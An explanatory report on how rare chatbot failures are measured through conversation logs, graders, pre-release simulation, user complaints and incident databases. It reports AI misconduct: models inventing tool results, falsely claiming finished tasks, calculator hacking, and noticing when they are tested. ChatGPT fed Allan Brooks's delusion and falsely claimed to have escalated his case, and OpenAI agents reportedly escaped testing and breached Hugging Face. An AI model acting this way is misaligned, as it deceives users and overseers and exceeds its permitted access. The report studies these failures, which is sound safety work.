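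The researchers also looked for signs of harm that had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had done something that did not reflect their own values. Some of them had sent a message Claude drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

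The researchers checked whether users liked such conversations by analyzing a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds, and for those in which the user had evidently adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values. A provider that relied on ratings might therefore learn about cases like the regretted message but miss cases like the conspiracy theory.

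The paper warns against treating its rates as precise. It covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over time. The classifiers made mistakes, and the summaries did not always match the conversations. The people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

The checks on the classifiers were also fairly loose. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating, but the model could rate a conversation severe when a person rated it moderate and still meet this standard. The first screening also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. "Fewer than one in 1,000" is a reasonable estimate of scale, but the study could not reliably distinguish a rate of 0.076% from one of 0.05%.

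### When most flags are false

Log studies depend on graders, which are models that label responses for a given behaviour. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of responses without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks a million responses, 352 of which contain calculator hacking. It catches about 317 of them and misses 35, but it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,648 responses. Only about 24% of its flags are correct, and using the number of flags to estimate the rate of calculator hacking would give almost four times the true rate.

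The same grader would look excellent in a typical trial. If half the trial's examples were real cases, about 99.9% of its flags would be right. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

But for rare behaviours, this works only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. A grader with a specificity of 99.87% would flag about 1,300 responses in a million even if none showed the behaviour, roughly as many as in the example above. To tell 99.87% from 99.9%, people would have to check by hand about 100,000 responses that don't show the behaviour.

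Real graders differ by more than this. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built four detectors for behaviours such as claiming to have emotions or offering to replace a user's friends. On the same sample of 10,066 responses from a public collection, the detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8%. Accuracy also varied with the kind of conversation. The detector that did best in the main test combined a filter that needs little compute with a language model that checked what the filter flagged. About 97% of its flags were correct on one set of conversations, but only about 76% were correct on excerpts from a companion app.

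One person could read the roughly 1,300 flagged responses in a few days and throw out the false alarms. This would not find the 35 missed cases, which are scattered among nearly a million unflagged responses.

### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

Ordinary log analysis finds failures only after users have been exposed to them. OpenAI has tried to estimate their rates before release by simulating a model's deployment. Williams and colleagues describe the method, which they published in July 2026:

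1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use graders to count each known kind, and treat its rate as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

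The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, but could do so only for categories of disallowed content, such as hate or violence.

Among those categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts involved extremist content. The models produced none in response to those prompts, before or after the change, so the test didn't indicate a direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and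 the challenging prompts in 16.

Forecasting the actual rate was harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Rate in the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true something its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
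| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change in the rate of calculator hacking would have been off by a factor of about three. In a preregistered test across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. It forecast rates better than the challenging prompts did, but the researchers had corrected some figures after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat that result as confirmation.

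They attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real systems. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could fix much of the problem, but not mistakes by the graders. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the actual rates, so a close match between the two does not show that either is correct.

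The method's clearest advantage is that its prompts look like ordinary use. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which may change how they behave. When asked to separate tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The researchers also measured how often a model mentioned being tested in its reasoning, and how often it considered how others would oversee it. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

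Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model working on live systems could do damage, such as deleting files. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, giving it access to the original session and a copy of the code. A model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation. The researchers repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats from 2023 and 2024. This version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Its estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. An outside group could use WildChat to compare models from companies that will not share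 their logs, though it would learn little from old chats about how today's agents behave.

Even private logs are too small a sample for the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### What the logs leave out

Published rates usually describe only part of a company's traffic. OpenAI's main study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the API, its coding agent Codex, and users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded business and API customers. A fault that appears mainly when patients upload test results or in a bank's customer-service bot could be common without affecting these figures.

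Even a complete log would not show what happened to the user, such as whether they stopped seeing friends. Akpinar and colleagues argue that companies cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it depends on a person's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. They instead count behaviours that might contribute to harm. One affectionate reply may do no damage, but fifty might if the chatbot keeps asking a lonely person to stay.

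Outsiders seldom get to choose what a provider looks for in its logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran and paid for the analysis, and its staff reviewed every group of conversations before sharing the results. The teams received only summaries and totals, so they could not read a conversation to check whether it was labelled correctly.

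Even summaries of conversations can expose users' private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted on their own copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers about further protections it was exploring. It also commissioned an outside privacy audit of the pilot, and the testers failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that the audit considered a capable enough attacker. Stricter filtering and access controls would reduce the risk, but would also make it harder for outsiders to check what a provider reports about rare failures.

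### Logs that users donate

Users can give researchers their own logs without waiting for the provider. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants uploaded their logs through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o.

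The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 28 labels and had a language model apply them to every message. The model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting it as sentient. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages. After messages in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't show that expressing romantic interest prolonged the conversations, since people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

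Because messages about suicide and violence are sensitive, two of the researchers read every user message the model had flagged for either. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

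These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm the public. The researchers sought out people who had been harmed and dropped logs with no sign of delusion, so the rate of delusional messages was bound to be high. The logs are more useful for showing how a crisis develops over months, which *Who's in Charge?* could not do because it studied single conversations. They can also be compared with events outside the chat. Journalists had investigated some of the cases before referring the people to the researchers, and their reporting confirmed events described in the logs.

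People who donate their chat logs take a privacy risk that removing names does not eliminate. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then used a language model to infer the writers' traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. It misclassified half of the women as men, so donors may be exposed or misidentified.

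Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. By the time people volunteer their logs, they have usually realised that something went wrong. A company could also find people who are still delusional and see nothing to complain about.

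## How user complaints become evidence

Most people who encounter a fault in a chatbot press the thumbs-down button, write to the company, post a screenshot or do nothing, and will never donate their logs. For a complaint to lead to a repair, the user has to notice the fault, blame the system rather than themselves, find somewhere to report it and describe what went wrong. The provider then has to pick out the report, reproduce the fault, repair it and, ideally, reply. Complaints are lost at every stage. If 1,000 people encounter a fault and half of those remaining drop out at each of the first four stages, the provider receives about 60 complaints.

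### Noticing a fault and putting it into words

Users don't complain about faults they can't perceive. OpenAI has run graders on millions of ChatGPT conversations, and they found problems that users had described outright, others that showed only in a shift in the user's tone, and a few that users apparently could not perceive.

People notice more when they can compare outputs. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were much better quality. About 74% of the students' 164 reports involved a comparison of this kind. The researchers' tool encouraged comparison by showing two sets of pictures side by side, which a chat window doesn't do.

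A user who notices a poor answer may still blame themselves for it, as several students did in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Such a user will probably reword the question, and if that works, they have no reason to report the first answer.

Users can also find it hard to describe a fault. Before building their tool, Deng and colleagues watched 11 people test the image model, and all of them struggled to explain what was harmful and why, even when they sensed a problem. One saw that the pictures of "poor people" all showed the same style of dress, but couldn't say why this was a problem. The finished tool therefore asked users what they had observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. Developers could often tell from the suggested fix what the user objected to, even if they didn't plan to carry it out. Of the 45 students,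 31 said the form's structure helped them put their thoughts into words.

### Choosing a channel

The table compares the main places a user can take a complaint. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for finding faults. A flaw report describes a reproducible fault, whether or not it has harmed anyone. A coordinated flaw report goes to every organisation that may need to act.

| Channel | What the recipient gets | Main weakness |
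|---|---|---|
| Rating button | A verdict on one particular reply | No explanation, and people often rate flattery highly |
| Feedback command | A comment, and often permission to look at the session | Reaches only the provider |
| Support form or email | The user's own account of what happened | Staff may mistake an unusual report for a routine question |
| Public post | An example that other users can try | Attention depends on the topic and on who posts it |
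| Regulator's complaint line | Complaints about several companies | The regulator has to ask the company for logs and repairs |
| Bug bounty | A detailed report, usually from a specialist | Often covers only security faults |
| Coordinated flaw report | A structured report that several companies can use | Takes more time and knowledge than most users have |

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so ordinary users probably know even less. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The rules on which reports qualify can also be confusing. Google's bounty programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports on only three, and it sends complaints about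 harmful content elsewhere.

The forms vary in length. OpenAI's bug-bounty form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires people to fill in at least 18. Long forms put people off, but cutting fields can leave out details engineers need. To repair a fault, a developer needs to know which version of the model the person used, where they were, and whether they reached it through the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

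A report to one company may not help another company's users. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same fault. Someone who finds an attack that works on several models has to fill in a separate form for each developer. In 2025, Longpre and others described AI reporting as neither streamlined nor interoperable. FLARE-AI, which they have since built, has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

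### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | The agent seemed less intelligent |
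| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of the agent's messages | The quality of its code fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first its staff had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither their own use of the product nor their tests reproduced the problems.

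The first change was a deliberate trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, the new setting gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained it. Anthropic learned from the complaints that users would rather wait for better work. Most users had kept the new default, so their settings alone would have been misleading.

The second was a mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session's history so the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it was doing its work. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated internal experiment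 made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks without seeing any decline. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a drop of 3%. No single user could have established a drop that small. If it meant that the agent completed 77% of tasks instead of 80%, a user would have needed to run about 2,900 tasks on each version to detect it, according to the formula used earlier to compare two groups of answers.

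LeadDev reports that one user, Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She concluded that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Records like hers can show when an agent's behaviour changed and by how much, but they don't contain the provider's code or list of experiments.

The symptoms were a poor guide to the causes. Deleting the reasoning also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anyone sorting complaints by topic would probably have separated "Claude is forgetful" from "my allowance has run out", although one bug probably caused both. Any of the three changes could have led to a complaint that Claude had become less intelligent.

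Anthropic credits the repair to people who used the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how much its tests missed. Users had detected two faults that the tests missed, and only Anthropic's engineers could find the causes.

The company replied more slowly than many users wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Users could not tell from outside whether the company was hiding a fault or had not yet managed to reproduce it.

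### When privacy rules hide the evidence

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, describes a bug that affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and more of them in the final week. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later identified a third. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code, and chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

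Anthropic's tests had also missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result will pass a model that makes a mistake and corrects it, while a user watching the work may see the mistake.

Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see what users write, especially when the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. These controls protected users but also made the bugs harder to find. They also make a feedback command more useful than an angry post, because it gives engineers an example they are allowed to examine. A user who writes only "Claude is terrible today" gives them little more than a date. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

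Anthropic also says that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users' complaints can't confirm or refute this, because a bug and a deliberate cutback could produce the same bad reply. Checking it would require the company's records.

### Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI

In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

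After nearly a month, Brooks realised what had happened and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether this was true, it claimed that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

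ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation for human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged one. A less sceptical user might have believed ChatGPT and never complained to OpenAI. Adler writes that another distressed user, who later died, believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply on how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He objected and asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team. Support then told him that chatbots can make things up, and suggested that he press thumbs-down on bad responses. He sent more detail and files of excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had read them. Unlike many complaints, his was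 specific and came with evidence, but it still failed at the sorting stage.

OpenAI had received other warnings earlier. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a copy of a New York Times investigation, reports that executives were receiving emails in March 2025 about strange, revelatory conversations. A few emails cannot show how common a problem is, but a provider can use them to decide what to count in its logs. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries the same investigation, reports that OpenAI's staff at the time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

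OpenAI has since said, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that when it detects a user who is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. When someone expresses suicidal intent, the model is supposed to direct them to a helpline or other professional help. It is unclear how much the team can review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A search for dangerous users might also have missed Brooks, who was reporting dangerous behaviour by the chatbot.

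### Users who test a system together

People who get no useful reply from a company can investigate with other users. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour by an algorithm in ordinary use and investigated it. The paper identifies four phases: somebody notices the behaviour, tells others, tests possible explanations with them and, in the best case, gets the company to act.

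In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a colleague with darker skin, and Twitter's software cropped the colleague out of the preview. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Others tried a long picture with Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested the result might be due to McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one, so users swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. After the users' tests, it promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to give people more control.

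Publicity, however, is a poor guide to whether users are right. Shen and colleagues compare two cases involving review sites:

- **Yelp.** Business owners suspected that the site hid favourable reviews of firms that refused to advertise. Other users suggested that the filter was removing reviews by people who looked illegitimate, such as those with no profile picture and few friends. The dispute led to many unsuccessful lawsuits and wide publicity, but nobody proved the bias.
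- **Booking.com.** Hotel guests who chose the lowest mark for everything found that the site gave the hotel 2.5 out of 10. The bias was real and easy to demonstrate, but it attracted little attention. The guests could not talk to one another on the site, and they had less at stake than the business owners. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

Chatbots are harder to test this way because their replies vary. Anyone could post the McConnell picture and look at the crop, but a group testing a chatbot has to repeat each question many times.

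Groups of users also miss some harms. In the image study by Deng and colleagues, 69% of the labels students gave to the people affected concerned race or gender. The researchers asked 84 online workers to check the reports, and on average about 80% of the workers understood why the reporter had found a picture harmful. In a few cases, every researcher understood the harm but most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that those reporters belonged to groups with few members among the workers. If so, a company that acted only on complaints most people agreed with would have ignored reports from these underrepresented groups.

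AI can help people find more faults, but it may also do some of the judging. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people try to provoke failures in shopping chatbots, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested things to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. With their help, the average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but people often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. A set of such reports might therefore contain far fewer independent human judgements than reports. Four specialists who reviewed the results wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether a successful attack could be repeated after a repair.

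### What a count of complaints can show

Researchers have estimated how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* describes a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Even for specific serious reactions, the median was 85%.

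Reporting rates vary too much to estimate the number of cases by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of severe skin reactions were reported. If between 82% and 98% of cases go unreported, 100 reports could represent from about 560 to 5,000 cases. Chatbot faults might go unreported even more often, since many cause no injury that a doctor would see.

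Drug-safety researchers therefore often look at the mix of reports instead of the total. The reporting odds ratio compares how often one kind of problem appears among reports about one drug with how often it appears among reports about other drugs:

reporting odds ratio = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

For a chatbot, a would be the number of complaints about the model that mention the problem, and b the number that do not. c and d would be the same counts for all other models. A result of 1 means the problem is equally common in both sets of complaints.

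Suppose that a provider has received 1,000 complaints about a new model, 40 of which say that it encouraged a delusion. Among 10,000 complaints about its older models, 100 say the same. Then a is 40, b is 960, c is 100 and d is 9,900, so

reporting odds ratio = (40 × 9,900) ÷ (960 × 100) ≈ 4.1

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 6.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation doesn't require the number of users, which outsiders rarely know. The estimate also stays the same if people report only a tenth of problems, as long as that fraction is the same for every problem and model.

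Publicity can break that condition. Suppose the new model is no worse than the old ones, and only 10 of its first 970 complaints mention delusions. The ratio is then about 1.0. A newspaper then runs a story about the new model and delusions, and 30 people who had such conversations weeks ago write in. The provider now has 40 such complaints out of 1,000, and the ratio rises to 4.1, although the model has not changed. The confidence interval does not reflect this error, because it accounts only for chance.

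Unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If the new model is worse, but an outage adds 3,000 complaints about slow replies, then 40 of the 4,000 complaints are about delusions. That is 1%, the same as for the older models, and the ratio falls from 4.1 to 1.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls the effect of publicity on reporting "notoriety bias" and notes that, according to recent studies, it matters less than people once thought. The bias can spread to similar products. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, reports of muscle breakdown could also increase for other drugs in the same class. A story about ChatGPT might likewise prompt complaints about Claude. The guide suggests comparing reports from before and after the publicity.

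Researchers who use the ratio carefully treat a high value as a reason to investigate. *Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis*, for example, presents its results as hypotheses, not as evidence that a drug caused the disease. A news story can prompt people to complain about earlier conversations, so an outsider with only the complaints can check when each conversation took place. A provider can also have a grader look for the behaviour in random samples of conversations with both models. If it is equally common in both, publicity becomes a likelier explanation for the extra complaints.

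## Incident databases and legal reporting duties

News stories and reports to government offices can also provide public evidence of a failure. Incident databases and reporting laws both cover incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, but they differ on which events count. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one database listed a single incident and another produced three overlapping entries. Experts disagree about whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

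### From news story to database entry

The table compares three collections of incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the second.

| Collection | Source | What counts | Who classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News stories and other published reports | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Human editors |
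| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles that software collects | Actual harm, with possible harm listed separately as a hazard | AI |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Reports in the AI Incident Database | Whatever that database includes | A language model, with spot-checks by people |

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. An editor then checks that the report describes a specific event, that the harm would not have happened without the AI, and that the harm goes beyond ordinary friction. Under the database's guide, editors should not treat a later article, lawsuit or correction as a new event.

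The AI Incident Database also counts near misses as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD would probably call such a case a hazard, because it reserves the word "incident" for actual harm.

The OECD's monitor relies much more on automation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then summarizes the event, gives a reason for classifying it as an incident or a hazard, and labels the harm.

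The MIT tracker adds harm ratings to the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a language model rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, such as financial loss and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT still describes patterns in the data as indicative, because reports vary in quality and reporting is voluntary.

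### How the Hugging Face break-in was recorded

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* links to 12 reports: three posts by the two companies, eight news stories and one technical reconstruction.

The entry gives the date as 11 July, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account of a weekend intrusion. The editor's notes also describe activity on other days, including nearly a million shortened links that the agents created between 9 and 13 July. The last note concerns the reconstruction, which outside researchers published on 25 September. An analyst who downloaded the entry in July would therefore have had a much less detailed account.

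The entry lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. But a linked Reuters story reports that the agent also compromised the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Anyone who counted victims from the list alone would miss that customer. A related entry covers 53 instances in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites, so a single entry can cover one event or dozens.

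The OECD's monitor has at least three entries that cover the break-in:

- **21 July.** OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no customer data was stolen, and classifies the event as disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **28 July.** OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four other platforms and reports that data was taken. It identifies the AI system as ChatGPT instead of the models OpenAI was testing.
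- **23 August.** OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds models from Meta and Anthropic and an investigation by Alabama.

Each wave of news probably formed a new group of articles. A reader can see that the entries overlap, but simply counting them would give three incidents.

### What the counts can show

One well-documented entry can establish that a kind of harm happens. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database listed the case of an Australian patient, Rebecca Green. An AI tool that transcribed her medical appointment had added a false claim that she used illegal drugs. The entry gives clinics with similar tools a reason to check their notes and gives researchers a hypothesis to test, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

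The number of entries depends on several things:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach a published report × share of those that become entries

The databases supply only the number of entries, and a chatbot with more entries can still be safer per use. Suppose that one chatbot has 60 entries and another has six. If people use the first 20 times as much, and journalists and editors treat both alike, the first causes half as much harm per use. If harm from the first is instead twice as likely to reach the news, the first causes a quarter as much harm per use.

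Trends have the same problem. If use grows by 50% and the share of harms that reach the news grows by a third, the number of entries doubles even though the systems are no more dangerous. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink just because journalists write more about something else.

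Listing dates can also mislead. In the same September week, editors added two cases of police officers using licence-plate readers to track women they knew, one case based on a news story from 2022. A chart by listing date would put both in September 2026.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could list the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people, and the database's editors group such repeats as variants of a known incident.

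Incident databases miss some harms because there is no single event to list. MIT acknowledges that its scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with other people, a change no journalist could have reported as an event on a particular day.

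### Why companies and governments share so little

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why they mostly have not.

Companies are often best placed to explain a failure, but a frank internal report on what went wrong could become evidence against them. An injured person who sues has to establish harm, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor notes that many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and flaw reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

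Governments already collect data on air accidents and drug reactions, but they have no tradition of tracking harm from what software produces. Collecting evidence that could increase powerful companies' liability is also politically difficult. Security data causes less conflict because governments and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and both benefit.

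McGregor therefore proposes that governments begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and extend the system later. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability.

He bases his explanation on long experience rather than a measurement of how much the fear of lawsuits reduces reporting. The proposal is realistic and would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would initially leave out Green's medical record, the man who ate bromide and Allan Brooks's delusion. Records written to limit liability might help engineers prevent the next injury but leave the person already injured with less evidence.

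### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They identify seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The last column of the table applies these choices to SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). It is based on the law's text, as published by CounselStack, and the state reporting page from Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

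| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | Developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, with some overlap with security |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
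| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
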